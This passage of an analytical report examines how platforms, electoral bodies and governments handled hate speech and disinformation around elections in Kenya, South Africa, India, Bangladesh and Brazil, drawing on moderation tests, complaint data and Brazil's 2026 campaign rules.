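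Meta had already published an account of its preparations, which said that besides removing hate speech, it had acted on more than 42,000 posts under its rules against violence and incitement in the six months to April 30. It had also rejected about 36,000 advertisements aimed at Kenya because the buyers had not completed its authorisation process or had left out the notice saying who paid. As in Brazil, such checks don't show that Facebook could recognise a call to violence.

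The government rejected the commission's threat within a day. Joseph Mucheru, the cabinet secretary for communications, wrote that it was "not clear what legal framework" the commission planned to use, and that the government would not shut down the internet. Other ministers made similar statements. Bridget Andere of Access Now agreed that Kenya had no legal framework for such a suspension, and warned that governments could use the platforms' failures as an excuse to block them.

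The ministers were right to oppose blocking Facebook, whatever their motives. A block would have removed every lawful post in Kenya along with the unlawful ones, and the one-week deadline fell just before the vote, when people most needed to find out where to go and what candidates had said. The commission may still have had a fair complaint about Facebook, but it had no proportionate penalty available, such as a fine or an order to act on particular posts. Its threat gave Meta little reason to change because ministers disowned it the next day.

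According to Madung, a senior official in Kenya's interior ministry had announced that the state would not prosecute politicians for hate speech until after the election, to avoid "wasting resources". Meanwhile, the state was threatening the company that carried the speech.

### What happens to a language when reviewers leave

When the commission made its threat, people in Nairobi were reviewing Facebook posts for Sama, the contractor whose staff handled posts from Ethiopia. Earlier in 2022, a former reviewer had sued Meta and Sama in Kenya. CJR reports that the reviewer alleged irregular pay, inadequate mental health support, action against union organising and violations of workers' privacy and dignity. Global Witness said individual reviewers were not to blame for the approved test advertisements, since their work was often deeply traumatic and little regard was given to their health.

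The working conditions described in these employment claims also affect users. Reviewers learn local slurs, party nicknames and old grievances on the job, and a contractor loses that knowledge when reviewers resign or burn out. If the contractor pushes the remaining reviewers to work faster, they are likely to judge by obvious signs, such as a weapon or a familiar insult, and miss a threat phrased as a joke about stains.

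Sama stopped reviewing for Meta in March 2023. The effect of losing a review centre depends on which languages its staff spoke, which a total headcount may not show. In a hypothetical case, a centre employs 40 reviewers for Amharic and three for Tigrinya, and the contractor that replaces it hires 42 for Amharic and one for Tigrinya. The total is the same, and the company can still list both languages as covered, but nobody can read a Tigrinya post while the only reviewer is asleep or on leave. If that reviewer removes a post by mistake, no colleague can review the appeal.

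The software also gets worse, though more slowly, because a single reviewer labels too few posts to train it on the terms people invent for the next election. A company can move English reviewing between cities fairly easily because it can find English speakers almost anywhere. For a smaller African language, it has to recruit in a few countries or among emigrants, who may have left before the current politicians and slang appeared. Keeping the same reviewers is therefore more valuable in the languages where a company employs the fewest people.

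### Kenya before the 2027 election

Kenya's next general election is due in 2027. From January to July 2025, the digital rights group Internet Sans Frontières and KenSafeSpace, a Kenyan coalition, monitored posts on X, Facebook and TikTok and collected reports from users through a form. The group's executive director describes the results in Just Security's *The Global Retreat from Content Moderation Is Endangering Free Expression*. Of the content they analysed, 43% showed strong signs of hate speech, 26% involved gender-based abuse and close to 30% posed a serious risk of electoral disinformation.

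These shares add up to about 100%, so they probably show the breakdown of material the researchers had already identified as harmful, not how common it was on the platforms. They don't establish that 43% of political posts in Kenya are hateful.

The individual examples are better evidence. One user called for violence against Muslims "worse than in 2007", a reference to killings that are widely known in Kenya. The post is hard to defend as a borderline case, yet it was still online in October 2025, with close to 400,000 views. A recurring false story was that the government was mobilising Somali-born citizens, most of them Muslim, to manipulate the election in favour of Ruto, by then president. Like the 2022 video about Ruto and the Kikuyu, it combined a claim about the vote with a reason to fear an ethnic group.

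Meanwhile, the Kenyan state has become more willing to punish speech. The authorities increasingly use the Computer Misuse and Cybercrimes Act to arrest bloggers, activists and influencers on vague accusations of spreading false information, according to Just Security. The article also cites Amnesty International research which found that the most potent disinformation often comes from state actors. If so, some of the officials who decide which falsehoods to pursue have a conflict of interest. Ministers promised in 2022 not to shut down the internet, but the authorities ordered disruptions to it during the anti-government protests of 2024. This is one reason the research group Freedom House rates Kenya's internet as only "partly free".

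The article argues that platforms encourage government measures such as arrests and shutdowns when they withdraw from moderation. That may be true of public opinion, since people who see threats left online are more likely to accept a government's claim that it must act. But Meta cut back its proactive detection in January 2025, after the disruptions of 2024, so that change cannot have caused them. Better moderation in Swahili would remove an excuse for such measures, but a government that wants to silence protesters would probably still have a motive to use them.

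The two dangers make it harder to design a remedy for 2027. Kenyans need a way to get threats removed within hours, but if the police or a ministry controls the process, officials can use it against bloggers who report on them. A complaint system would have to be quick, apply published definitions and prevent politicians from ruling on posts about themselves.

### South Africa's complaint channel

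In South Africa, anyone can use a website or app called Real411 to report online disinformation, hate speech, incitement to violence or harassment of journalists. It handles complaints in all eleven languages that the electoral commission lists as official. Moxii Africa, a non-profit known until recently as Media Monitoring Africa, runs the service with the commission. Real411 has operated since the 2019 election.

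Media Monitoring Africa's *Tracking Trends from Real411* (2024) explains how it judged a complaint in that year's general election:

1. Three reviewers, with expertise in media, technology and law, assessed the post and gave reasons.
2. They compared it with definitions drawn from South African law. For disinformation, the Electoral Act requires a false statement and an intention to disrupt the election, influence it, or create hostility or fear in order to influence it.
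3. They asked whether the public interest nevertheless favoured leaving the post up.
4. A senior member of the secretariat considered their views and made an independent decision, which Real411 published with its reasons.
5. Anyone aggrieved by the decision could appeal to a body chaired by a retired judge of the Constitutional Court.

A South African whose complaint fails can find out why, in contrast to the 96-hour rejections in Myanmar and the notices without reasons that news outlets there received. But Real411's decisions are not binding. It can refer a case to the platform, the commission, the police or another public body, and each decides for itself what to do. Real411 also depended on donations and largely on volunteers, who fitted reviews around their regular jobs. Such a system can examine a few hundred posts carefully, but it could not replace a platform's own reviewers.

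In 2024 Real411 received 286 or 289 election complaints (the organisation gives both figures), up from 99 in 2019 and 50 in the 2021 local elections. Some concerned fairly harmless rumours, such as claims that people with false nails could not vote or that the commission's pens contained disappearing ink. More serious complaints concerned party representatives who announced false results on official accounts while counting continued, including in KwaZulu-Natal, a province at high risk of violence after the vote.

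Reviewers upheld 53% of the disinformation complaints they completed and dismissed the other 47%, which shows why a platform can't simply remove whatever people report. One complaint was about a post comparing Israel's government to the Nazis. Media Monitoring Africa considered the post deeply offensive, but more offensive than misleading.

Meta had given the electoral commission and Media Monitoring Africa a "trusted flagger" account for sending it urgent complaints. But Media Monitoring Africa wrote that it had little information about what action platforms took on its referrals or how long they took to act. The 53% therefore measures how often complainants were right, not how often platforms removed content.

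### New rules for the 2026 local elections

Media Monitoring Africa had recommended a code of conduct to support Real411, and the Electoral Commission of South Africa issued a Disinformation Code on September 4, 2026, two months before the local elections of November 4. The code requires parties, candidates and people acting on their behalf to correct false information within 36 hours of learning of it, label AI-generated content and report online disinformation to Real411, according to ITWeb's *IEC gazettes code to tackle election disinformation* (2026). The commission stresses in *Electoral Commission introduces new Disinformation Code ahead of 2026 Local Government Elections* (2026) that the code permits lawful criticism, satire and parody.

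The code puts the duty on politicians, whom Kenya's officials had chosen not to prosecute during the 2022 campaign. But in 2024, Media Monitoring Africa found that well-known leaders seldom shared the more extreme material and that their supporters usually did. The code doesn't cover supporters who post without instructions or payment from a party, and only the platform can act quickly on those posts.

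For that, the commission relied on an agreement with Google, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and Moxii Africa, announced on October 20, 2026. SAnews' *IEC enters into partnership to counter disinformation* (2026) sets out its terms. The partners promised to cooperate in good faith, form a working group, run awareness campaigns and train parties. When the commission refers a post, the platform should acknowledge it and process it promptly under its own policies, but does not have to share confidential user data.

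The commission's chief electoral officer, Sy Mamabolo, said the agreement would enable "instantaneous remedial action against disinformation peddlers", but a referral only moves a post up the queue. The platform still applies its own rules, so a falsehood that breaks South African law but no platform rule can stay online. The published terms set no deadline in hours and did not require platforms to report what they did with each referral, information that Media Monitoring Africa had lacked in 2024. The commission announced the agreement only 15 days before the election, whereas the companies had signed the previous one about ten months before the 2024 vote.

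### Complaints in 2026, and the absence of X

The published complaint counts for 2026 cover different periods and don't give a single total. Real411 received 184 complaints between July 31 and August 31, and about 110 of them (60%) related to the elections (Moxii Africa, *Electoral stakeholders target online disinformation ahead of local government elections*). By October 20 the commission had received more than 700 complaints about election misinformation, many of them about misused photographs and AI-generated content (Patel, 2026, *IEC receives over 700 election misinformation complaints*). On November 6, a researcher at Stellenbosch University also put the number of reported items at about 700 (Moxii Africa, *IEC emerges as major disinformation target as vote counting continues*).

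Two other numbers from election week are easy to misread. ITWeb's *IEC tool flags misinformation spread on socials* (2026) reports 34 complaints to Real411. That figure can only be part of the campaign's total and may cover just a few days around the vote. The commission said on November 5 that it had received just over 800 complaints, according to allAfrica's *South Africa* (2026). It was answering questions about complaints and irregularities in general, so that figure may include disputes at polling stations.

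A total near 700 complaints would be more than double the number in 2024 and 14 times the number in the previous local elections. Disinformation may not have grown as fast. More people may have heard of Real411, and from September the code obliged parties to report what they saw, which probably encouraged them to report one another. But complaints were already arriving at 46 a week in August, before the code existed.

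None of these counts shows how many complaints reviewers upheld or which languages the posts were in, and the 2024 figures have no language breakdown either. Leaving out language is a serious omission in a country where Facebook approved every hateful test advertisement in Xhosa and Zulu. If most complaints concern English posts, Real411 may be drawing the platforms' attention to the language they already handle best. It could settle the question by adding the language of each post to its data.

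Most complaints were about X, which accounted for 63% of the total in 2024 and 20 of the 34 made in election week in 2026. TikTok had eight of the 34, and Facebook and WhatsApp had three each. X declined an invitation to join the agreement for the 2024 election and was not among the companies that signed in 2026. The platforms with which the commission had a direct channel therefore accounted for a minority of the complaints.

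X's share of complaints doesn't measure its share of disinformation. Most posts on X are public, so a journalist or party worker can easily find and report them. Only the members of a WhatsApp group can see its messages, and they may be friends or relatives of the sender. WhatsApp accounted for 10% of complaints in 2024, but the problem there may be much larger than that figure suggests. Meta's signature does little to solve it, because Meta can't read the encrypted messages.

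South Africa also uses criminal law. On November 6, government spokesperson William Baloyi said that misinformation and disinformation "are criminal acts" and that police had already arrested people for them (SAnews, *Government reiterates warning against election misinformation*, 2026). His example of a breach was sharing a photograph of oneself with a marked ballot, which concerns ballot secrecy and need not involve a falsehood. His statement was also broader than the offence Real411 applies, which requires intent. Someone who forwards a wrong result in good faith has spread misinformation without committing that offence. Media Monitoring Africa had warned in 2024 that criminal penalties are a blunt instrument for speech and belong only in the most extreme cases. South Africa is better placed than Kenya to follow that advice because people there can complain to an independent body before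 involving the police.

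## India and Bangladesh: hate speech reported and left online

When researchers reported anti-Muslim videos to platforms around India's 2024 election, nearly all the videos stayed up. Indians depend mostly on the platforms' own reporting tools, whereas South Africans can report a hateful post to Real411 and get a decision with reasons. Weak software is part of the explanation, since Facebook's investigators complained of missing Hindi and Bengali classifiers in documents that became public in 2021. But the platforms didn't need software to find these videos, because the researchers had already reported them.

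### Sexist abuse on YouTube and Koo

In 2024, Global Witness and the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, published *Letting hate flourish*, a test of the reporting tools on YouTube and Koo, an Indian service similar to Twitter that closed in July 2024. The researchers looked for real content in Hindi and English that attacked women because of their sex and clearly broke the platforms' hate speech rules. In November 2023 they reported 79 videos on YouTube and 23 posts on Koo, giving details of each violation. They covered India and the United States because both countries had national elections in 2024.

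Global Witness called the companies' response "lax" in both countries, which suggests that the problem was not confined to Hindi. The study is less useful for judging whether moderation was worse in Hindi, or by how much. The researchers used content they found online, not translations of the same text, so a gap between the languages could reflect how blatant the examples were or who had published them. With only 23 posts on Koo, a sizeable gap could also arise by chance. A few months later, Global Witness and Access Now tested YouTube's advertising review and found the same problem in English, Hindi and Telugu.

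### Reports about anti-Muslim videos

Around India's 2024 general election, researchers reported 26 videos on the YouTube channel of Sudarshan News, a Hindi television station, for hate speech and misinformation about Muslims. YouTube took no action, according to the Tech Justice Law Project (2024). One of the station's themes was "vote jihad", which presents voting by Muslims as part of a religious war. The station publishes under its own name, so the source should have been easy for YouTube to identify.

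A larger test covered speeches at rallies. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *Social Media and Hate Speech in India* (2025) counted 1,165 in-person events in 2024 at which speakers attacked Muslims or Christians. The center's researchers traced 995 videos of these events to the accounts that first uploaded or streamed them, most often on Facebook and YouTube. They reported 183 videos to Facebook, YouTube and Instagram. By early February 2025, Facebook had removed three, and the other 180 were still online. According to The Quint, the speakers used several languages, including Hindi, Marathi and Gujarati. The Quint also writes that Instagram removed none of 167 reported posts.

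These results resemble those from Myanmar, where Facebook removed three of 100 posts when they were first reported. The Indian researchers judged the videos by the platforms' own rules on violence and incitement rather than by international law, so it is harder for the companies to argue that the material was hateful but permitted. They could still dispute the researchers' reading of particular speeches. Neither this study nor the Myanmar one had a comparison group in English.

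Hate speech in songs is harder for software to detect. Before communal violence in the town of Karauli in April 2022, people at a rally played a Hindi song in which "those who wear skull caps" would bow down and swords would do the talking. The line refers to Muslims without naming them. Columbia Journalism Review's *YouTube hosts Hindutva pop videos that violate its hate policies, auto-generates more* describes an investigation that found similar songs on YouTube, some in videos that YouTube's own system had generated. (Hindutva is the ideology of Hindu nationalism.) YouTube acted after it reviewed the investigators' full dataset. Its staff could evidently recognise the violations once journalists had collected them, but ordinary users reporting one song at a time can't count on that attention.

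### Whether Facebook spared ruling-party politicians

In August 2020 The Wall Street Journal reported that Facebook had been reluctant to apply its hate speech rules to several politicians from India's governing Hindu nationalist party, the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP). One of them, the state legislator T. Raja Singh, had promoted deadly violence against Rohingya refugees and urged people to vandalise mosques, according to the Association for Progressive Communications' *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*. The newspaper reported that Facebook's staff had concluded that Singh broke the rules, but the company's top policy executive in India opposed punishing BJP politicians because it would damage Facebook's business there. If that is right, Facebook understood the posts, and better language software would not have led it to remove them.

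Facebook replied that it enforced its rules without regard to anyone's political position or party. It conceded that the executive had raised concerns about political consequences, but said these were not the only factor. Ravi Shankar Prasad, then the BJP government's information technology minister, alleged the opposite bias in a September 2020 letter to Mark Zuckerberg, accusing Facebook's Indian staff of discriminating against users with right-of-centre views.

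The newspaper's account is good evidence of how Facebook handled a few prominent people, but showing that the company treated the BJP's supporters more gently in general would require comparing its decisions on similar posts from different parties. Meta commissioned an assessment of its effect on human rights in India, and in 2022 more than 20 civil society groups, including APC, asked the company to publish the full text.

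Facebook and Instagram banned Singh in September 2020, within weeks of the newspaper's report, but the ban had limited effect. In *India’s Hate Speech Crisis and the Myth of Neutral Platforms*, Sathuluri (2026) notes that fan pages, supporters' groups and proxy accounts promoting Singh still had more than 1.1 million followers and members in 2024. Meta removed three large Facebook groups and four Instagram accounts only after the Center for the Study of Organized Hate had documented them. Meta could presumably have found many of these pages by searching for Singh's name, whatever language their members wrote in.

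### Hate from real and verified accounts

The organisations that spread hate speech in India mostly use their own names, unlike the army's hidden network in Myanmar, and many of their accounts are verified. Official accounts streamed 266 hate speeches by senior BJP leaders during 2024, according to the Center for the Study of Organized Hate. Facebook can't apply its rule against "coordinated inauthentic behaviour" to a party that streams a rally from its official page. It would have to judge the speech itself and then act against a governing party.

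The center counted 1,318 hate speech events in 2025, 13% more than in 2024. Sathuluri writes that videos of 1,278 of them first appeared on social media, including 942 on Facebook. The Vishwa Hindu Parishad, a Hindu nationalist organisation, and its youth wing, the Bajrang Dal, organised 289 of the events. After gunmen attacked tourists at Pahalgam in Kashmir in April 2025, the researchers recorded 98 rallies in 16 days. Some speakers called Muslims "vermin" or told Hindus to pick up weapons. Party workers and activists could pass a clip from a national page to state pages, district groups and neighbourhood WhatsApp groups within minutes.

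Two of the center's figures can mislead. If the researchers learned of many events from online videos, the share of events with online videos will be close to 100% regardless of how many other rallies were never posted. The center also found that 88% of the events took place in states governed by the BJP or its allies, but those parties govern most of India's states, so the figure exaggerates the contrast with the other states.

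Speakers explicitly incited violence in 308 of the speeches. Many of the other speeches spread conspiracy theories, such as the claim that Muslims court Hindu women to convert them. Since January 2025, Meta has generally acted on less severe violations only after a user reports them, and people who follow a Bajrang Dal page are unlikely to report its speeches.

Sathuluri argues that removing one post at a time can't stop such networks, because another account soon uploads the same speech. He proposes that platforms recommend fewer posts from accounts that repeatedly join coordinated harassment, and switch off simultaneous cross-posting for organised hate groups. This would slow a clip's spread without requiring reviewers in every dialect to judge each copy. It would also give companies considerable power over legal political organisations, so they would need to publish their criteria and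 allow appeals. Sathuluri adds that moderation is worst in India's regional languages, which is plausible, but he gives no figures by language.

The BJP promised "positive content" when it appointed a new social media team in 2026. In *BJP promises ‘positive content’*, Mehrotra (2026) examined the new members' records and found doctored videos, deleted posts and deleted X accounts.

### Government demands for removal

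Platforms in India respond much faster to the state than to users. The Information Technology Rules of 2021 gave them 36 hours to remove content after a government order, and a company that failed to comply could lose its protection from liability for what users post. Companies run no comparable risk when they ignore a user's report about a hateful speech.

The Indian government has also used its powers against people who document hate speech. *Takedown Of Hate Tracker Highlights Secrecy Around Modi Govt's Internet Censorship Practices* (Das, 2024) reports that in January 2024 the government blocked the website and X account of Hindutva Watch, a US-based group that records attacks on religious minorities. In *How Social Media Platforms Work Hand-in-Hand With The Modi Govt* (Sakunia, 2024), journalists said that YouTube blocked or stopped paying channels critical of the government while far-right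 channels that spread hate speech stayed up. This is an allegation by people with a grievance, but the Sudarshan News test supports the claim about far-right channels.

Under the ordinary procedure, a channel's owners can respond before a block becomes final. The editors of Bolta Hindustan, a YouTube news channel, received no notice of the block on their channel and had no way to appeal it, according to Reuters Institute's *Indian journalists turned to YouTube to dodge Modi’s censorship*. An emergency procedure lets officials block content at once on grounds, such as public order, that the Internet Freedom Foundation considers too vague.

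Officials sometimes have good reason to get posts removed. In October 2026, Delhi Police had about 300 posts taken down during protests in the capital, after arresting a man over a fabricated AI video (Waje (2026), in *Delhi Police gets 300 social media posts taken down*). Some of the posts may well have been false and dangerous, but without a public list, nobody outside the police and the platforms can tell how many merely criticized the authorities.

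YouTube removed 2.9 million videos in India in the last quarter of 2024, nearly 30% of its worldwide total. This figure includes videos that YouTube took down under its own rules, for example as spam, so it is a poor measure of government pressure, although Sathuluri cites it as evidence of how much India removes. It also does not show that YouTube removed much hate speech.

### AI-generated videos in Assam

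On September 15, 2025, the BJP's branch in Assam, a north-eastern Indian state with a large Muslim minority, posted a 36-second AI-generated video on X. It showed an imaginary Assam that Muslims had taken over after the BJP lost power. The closing lines predicted a "90% Muslim population" and told viewers to choose their vote carefully. Those lines and the caption were in English, according to The Wire's *Ahead of 2026 Polls, Assam BJP Posts Islamophobic Video* (2025), so an English-speaking moderator could have understood the message without a translator.

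On September 17 a spokesperson for the opposition Congress party asked the Election Commission of India on X whether it objected to the video, according to Scroll's *Congress accuses Assam BJP of ‘spreading venom’ through AI-generated video* (2025). Congress's Assam branch filed a complaint the next day. The Bodoland region of Assam voted for its regional council on September 22. On October 7, 22 days after the video went up and 15 days after the vote, the Supreme Court asked the BJP's Assam branch and X to respond to an application for the video's removal (Scroll's *SC issues notice on plea seeking removal of AI-generated video*). The court had not ordered anyone to take it down. The BJP branch had kept posting about Muslims for weeks, according to The Wire's *Assam BJP's X Handle*.

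The Election Commission had not responded when The Wire first reported on the video. The commission had acted faster the year before, during the national election. On May 4, 2024, the BJP's Karnataka branch posted an animated video on X that caricatured two Congress leaders and targeted Muslims. The post disappeared on May 8 after the commission ordered its removal (JURIST, *India ruling party deletes X post targeting Muslims after Election Commission order*, 2024), but Karnataka had finished voting the day before.

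The commission's powers may partly explain the difference. Its code of conduct for parties takes effect when it announces an election, and in September 2025 it had not yet announced Assam's state assembly election. A separate state body runs the Bodoland vote. A party can therefore publish communal material months before an election, when the commission has least authority over it. X's own rules, by contrast, apply all year.

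The Assam BJP later published another AI-generated video before the 2026 state election. Congress said it amounted to "a call for mass violence and genocide", and Indian media noticed that one of the Muslim men in it resembled a sitting Congress member of parliament. The BJP deleted the video itself after an outcry. According to The Muslim News, Ranjib Kumar Sarma, a local BJP leader, told reporters, "There is no comment. It has been deleted." Assam's chief minister, Himanta Biswa Sarma, had not commented publicly at the time.

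Communal messages can be made without AI. On November 8, 2026, the chief minister posted real footage of a bulldozer knocking down buildings as a Muslim man looked on, set to a celebratory song. He called the demolition *ghar ki safai*, or cleaning the house, which Hindus traditionally do before Diwali. *Homes razed, families displaced* (Bhattacharyya, 2026) reports that the authorities had demolished hundreds of homes and several mosques in four districts. A correct machine translation of the Hindi phrase would refer only to housework. A reviewer would have to connect the phrase with the footage and know whose homes were being demolished to see why many Muslims would take it as an insult. Even then, it is debatable whether the post breaks a rule against hate speech.

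### Nearly half a million posts in Bangladesh

Bangladesh voted on February 12, 2026, in its first general election since a mass uprising forced Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina from office in 2024. Build Up, a non-profit that studies technology and conflict, monitored Facebook, TikTok and X from August 2025 to the end of February with British government funding. Build Up's *Understanding Harmful Digital Narratives and Behaviours ahead of the 2026 Bangladesh Elections* (2026) summarises about 499,000 posts.

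For Build Up's *Understanding Digital Narratives and Behaviors Ahead of the 2026 Bangladesh Elections* (2026), researchers used the organization's monitoring tool, Phoenix, to gather public posts by searching for election terms, party slogans, political issues, and the names of leaders and institutions. In the first phase they collected 199,000 items and classified 71,200 of them under six topics, including hate speech, incitement to violence and foreign interference. They also tracked narrower themes. The table gives the main counts as numbers and as percentages of the 499,000 total.

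| What the post contained | Posts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | about 40,000 | 8% |
| Misinformation or disinformation | 35,600 | 7% |
| Claims of foreign interference, mainly by India | 28,600 | 6% |
| Calls for calm, tolerance and unity | 18,300 | 4% |
| Claims of violence or massacre | 16,600 | 3% |
| Disputes over the legitimacy of the 2024 uprising | 15,900 | 3% |
| Incitement to violence | 14,200 | 3% |
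| Accusations that others were spreading disinformation | 13,600 | 3% |
| Gender-based abuse | 4,000 | 1% |

Build Up describes the calls for calm as the largest "narrative", although the table contains bigger groups. It apparently counts broad topics such as hate speech separately from the themes within them. The finding is still encouraging, but the ranking depends on how finely the researchers divided the harmful material.

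Incitement rose sharply after the assassination of Sharif Osman Hadi, a political activist, in December 2025. Some users called for confrontation or threatened politicians, and others defended mob violence as a legitimate response. A yearly average would hide such a surge, and a platform would need extra Bengali reviewers within hours of the news. Misinformation followed a different pattern, with influential accounts repeating unchecked rumours. On the eve of the vote, Dawn's *Bangladesh election* (2026) found fabricated quotations, doctored images and AI-generated scenes of politicians circulating on Facebook.

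Post counts don't measure how many people saw the material. According to Build Up's *Understanding Harmful Digital Narratives and Behaviours ahead of 2026 elections* (2026), TikTok had fewer relevant posts than Facebook but exceptionally high engagement, so a few TikTok videos could have reached more voters than thousands of Facebook posts.

The election was largely peaceful, with a reported turnout of 59.44% and a few violent incidents outside Dhaka (Ferdous 2026, in *Understanding Digital Narratives and Behaviors Ahead of the 2026 Bangladesh Elections*). Build Up concludes that a small number of parties, their media teams and prominent commentators produced much of the hostility, and that it did not reflect the mood of ordinary voters. This is a good reason not to predict violence from the volume of angry posts. The posts may still have done harm, since threats can drive a woman out of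 politics or frighten a Hindu family without causing a riot on election day.

The study also can't show how well the platforms moderated Bengali. The researchers could collect only posts that were online when they searched, so anything the platforms had already removed is missing. The findings also don't include how many posts disappeared later. Human Rights Myanmar learned more about moderation from only 232 posts by tracking and reporting them.

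Build Up's categories also differ from the platforms' rules. Its hate speech total includes posts that called political opponents "terrorists" or *razakars*, a name for people who collaborated with Pakistan's army in the 1971 war of independence. That accusation can be dangerous, but Meta's hate speech policy doesn't protect people on the basis of political affiliation. Many of the claims about Indian interference would be ordinary political argument even if they were wrong. The 8% therefore can't be used to estimate how many violations the platforms missed. Build Up recommends that TikTok increase its moderation capacity and publish regular reports in Bengali, which would help fill the gap in the evidence.

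### Bengali on both sides of the border

Bengali is the main language of Bangladesh and of the Indian state of West Bengal, and millions of people speak it in Assam. Meta could use one classifier for both countries, but it is unknown whether it moderates Bengali equally well in both. The Indian test advertisements on Facebook included some in Bengali, but the total combines them with those in four other languages, and there is no comparable figure for Bangladesh.

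One set of labels might not suit both countries, because Muslims are a minority in India and the majority in Bangladesh. Build Up found that hate speech against Bangladesh's religious minorities was especially visible around Hindu festivals. In Assam, Himanta Biswa Sarma's critics accuse him of inflaming hostility to Bengali-speaking Muslims. A reviewer from Dhaka would recognise *razakar* but might miss an insult specific to Assam, where much of the abuse of Bengali speakers is in other languages.

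The same post can also mean something different across the border. In 2024, speakers in India used reports of attacks on Hindus in Bangladesh to stir up hatred of Indian Muslims, according to the Center for the Study of Organized Hate. A Bengali post with a photograph of a burned temple may accurately warn Hindus nearby, and the same photograph may appear in India the next day with a call for revenge. If a platform removes every copy of the photograph, it silences the people under attack. To compare the two countries fairly, researchers could report the same Bengali posts from accounts in Dhaka and Kolkata, and record what the platform removes and how long it takes.

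## Brazil: missed disinformation in 2022, disputed removals in 2026

Brazil's experience suggests that weak language software is not the main reason platforms miss harmful posts. If it were, Brazil should be one of the better-protected countries in the Global South, because more than 200 million Brazilians speak Portuguese and platforms have plenty of text and labelled posts for training their systems. Facebook also put Brazil in its top tier for election protection in 2019, and Brazilian judges can order platforms to remove a post within hours. Yet Facebook left up a call to besiege Congress days before a mob broke into it in January 2023. In October 2026, the main complaint was the opposite. Supporters of President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva accused Meta of wrongly restricting them before a close runoff.

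### The electoral court and Meta's work with it

The Superior Electoral Court runs Brazil's national elections, writes the campaign rules and settles disputes about them. Unlike South Africa's electoral commission, which can only refer posts to platforms, the court can fine platforms that ignore its orders. Ten days before the 2022 presidential runoff, it set a deadline of two hours, or one hour around polling day, for platforms to obey orders to remove false claims about the electoral process. A platform that missed the deadline owed at least R$100,000 (about $19,000) for each additional hour.

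Faster removal doesn't make it easier to decide what to remove. During the same campaign, one of the court's judges refused to order the removal of a video that linked Lula to corruption cases. A majority overruled him and gave Twitter 24 hours to take it down, according to Itabira Online. The court's president, Alexandre de Moraes, said the video manipulated true premises and produced "second-generation disinformation". The judges disagreed even though they were all native speakers with time to hear arguments. A classifier that compares each statement with a list of known falsehoods would miss a video like this, whose individual statements are true.

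Meta put real effort into Brazil. According to Meta (2022), 4.7 million people signed up for the court's information service on WhatsApp between April 1 and October 2, 2022, and it handled 3 million interactions on the weekend of the first round. Around the 2024 municipal elections, Meta (2024) reported more than 2.9 million removals in Brazil from Facebook, Instagram and Threads for bullying, hate speech, and violence and incitement, most before any user complained. This total shows that Meta's software was acting on large numbers of Portuguese posts, but like the company's figures for Myanmar and Kenya, it doesn't show how much Meta missed.

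### The attacks on the voting machines

Jair Bolsonaro, the right-wing president who sought re-election in 2022, had claimed for years without evidence that Brazil's electronic voting machines were open to fraud. In July 2022 he repeated the claim to foreign ambassadors, and the electoral court later barred him from office until 2030 for doing so. Meanwhile, Facebook's advertising review approved test advertisements containing false election claims.

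Lula beat Bolsonaro on October 30 by 50.9% to 49.1%. Some of Bolsonaro's supporters camped outside army bases and asked the military to intervene. On January 8, 2023, a week after Lula took office, thousands of them broke into Congress, the Supreme Court and the presidential palace in Brasília.

Some invitations to Brasília used the code name *Festa da Selma* (Selma's party), a play on *selva* (jungle), which Brazilian soldiers use as a greeting. A fluent reviewer in Lisbon could easily mistake this for a birthday invitation. Other posts used slogans that sounded reasonable, such as a demand for the voting machines' source code, although the electoral court had already opened the code to inspection. More Portuguese training data would help with these posts only if it included labelled recent examples from Brazil.

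Nobody has shown how many rioters would have stayed at home if platforms had removed such posts. Bolsonaro could also spread his claims through television and rallies, and much of the organising took place in private messages.

### Seven reviewers and a general's speech

On January 3, 2023, a Facebook user called for a siege of Congress as "the last alternative", without using code. The words captioned a video of a speech by a Brazilian general who supported Bolsonaro, in which he told people to take to the streets and go to Congress and the Supreme Court. The video then showed a fire in the square where the three branches of government have their buildings, with text urging people to storm it.

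Four users reported the post seven times over two days. Seven reviewers looked at it, and all left it up. Meta later told the Oversight Board that the reviewers were based in Europe, spoke fluent Portuguese and had the cultural knowledge to review Brazilian posts. Meta removed the post on January 20, 12 days after the riot, after the board took an interest in the case. In June 2023 the board ruled that leaving it up had been wrong, and Meta agreed.

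All seven reviewers missed the violation, which is the best single piece of evidence that language coverage isn't enough. If each had independently had an 80% chance of recognising it, the chance of all seven missing it would have been about one in 78,000. They more likely shared a problem, such as instructions that didn't make clear what counted as a call to storm a building. Meta suggested they might have misread the user's intent, missed the violation in the video or been confused by frequent changes to the guidance. It couldn't say which, because its reviewers don't normally record their reasons. The same gap in its records had made the Raya Kobo decision in Ethiopia hard to explain.

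Meta also had a rule that covered the post. It had designated Brazil a temporary high-risk location before the election, and in such places it banned calls to enter government buildings by force. The board recommended that Meta develop a way to measure whether its election work succeeds and publish the results. A count of removals would not have revealed this failure, because Meta had left the post up.

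### The suspension of X in 2024

X, formerly Twitter, directly challenged the courts' authority. Moraes, who also sits on the Supreme Court, had ordered it to block accounts he was investigating for attacks on democratic institutions. Elon Musk, the company's owner, called the orders censorship, and X closed its Brazilian office in August 2024. When it failed to name a legal representative in the country, Moraes ordered internet providers to block the whole service from August 30. Anyone who used a virtual private network to reach X risked a fine of R$50,000 a day.

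X gave in to Brazil's ban, paying its fines, blocking the accounts and naming a representative. Brazilians regained access on October 8, two days after the first round of the municipal elections. Kenya, by contrast, had dropped its 2022 threat to block Facebook.

The block deprived millions of people of a place for lawful political argument for more than five weeks, including election day. Because it punished X for disobeying orders rather than for poor detection, it gave the company a strong reason to obey the next order but no reason to look for threats that no judge had seen.

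X has since been more cooperative in Brazil than in South Africa, where it did not join the election agreements of 2024 and 2026. Correio Braziliense (2026) reports that X, Meta, Google, TikTok, Telegram, Kwai and LinkedIn signed up to the electoral court's programme against disinformation at a meeting on July 16, 2026. The suspension probably contributed to X's cooperation in Brazil.

### The rules for 2026

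The court approved new campaign rules on March 2, 2026. The text, Tribunal Superior Eleitoral's *Resolução nº 23.755* (2026), amends a longer resolution from 2019. Its main provisions for platforms are:

- They must remove certain content without a court order, including false or technically unproven claims that discredit the voting machines. They must tell the user why and allow an appeal.
- Once they know that the court has ordered a post down, they must also remove copies and posts that are substantially the same.
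- For 72 hours before the vote ends and 24 hours afterwards, nobody may publish new AI-generated material that uses the image or voice of a candidate or public figure, even with a label.
- AI services may not recommend or rank candidates, express a preference, or favour or disfavour anyone directly or indirectly, even if a user asks them to.
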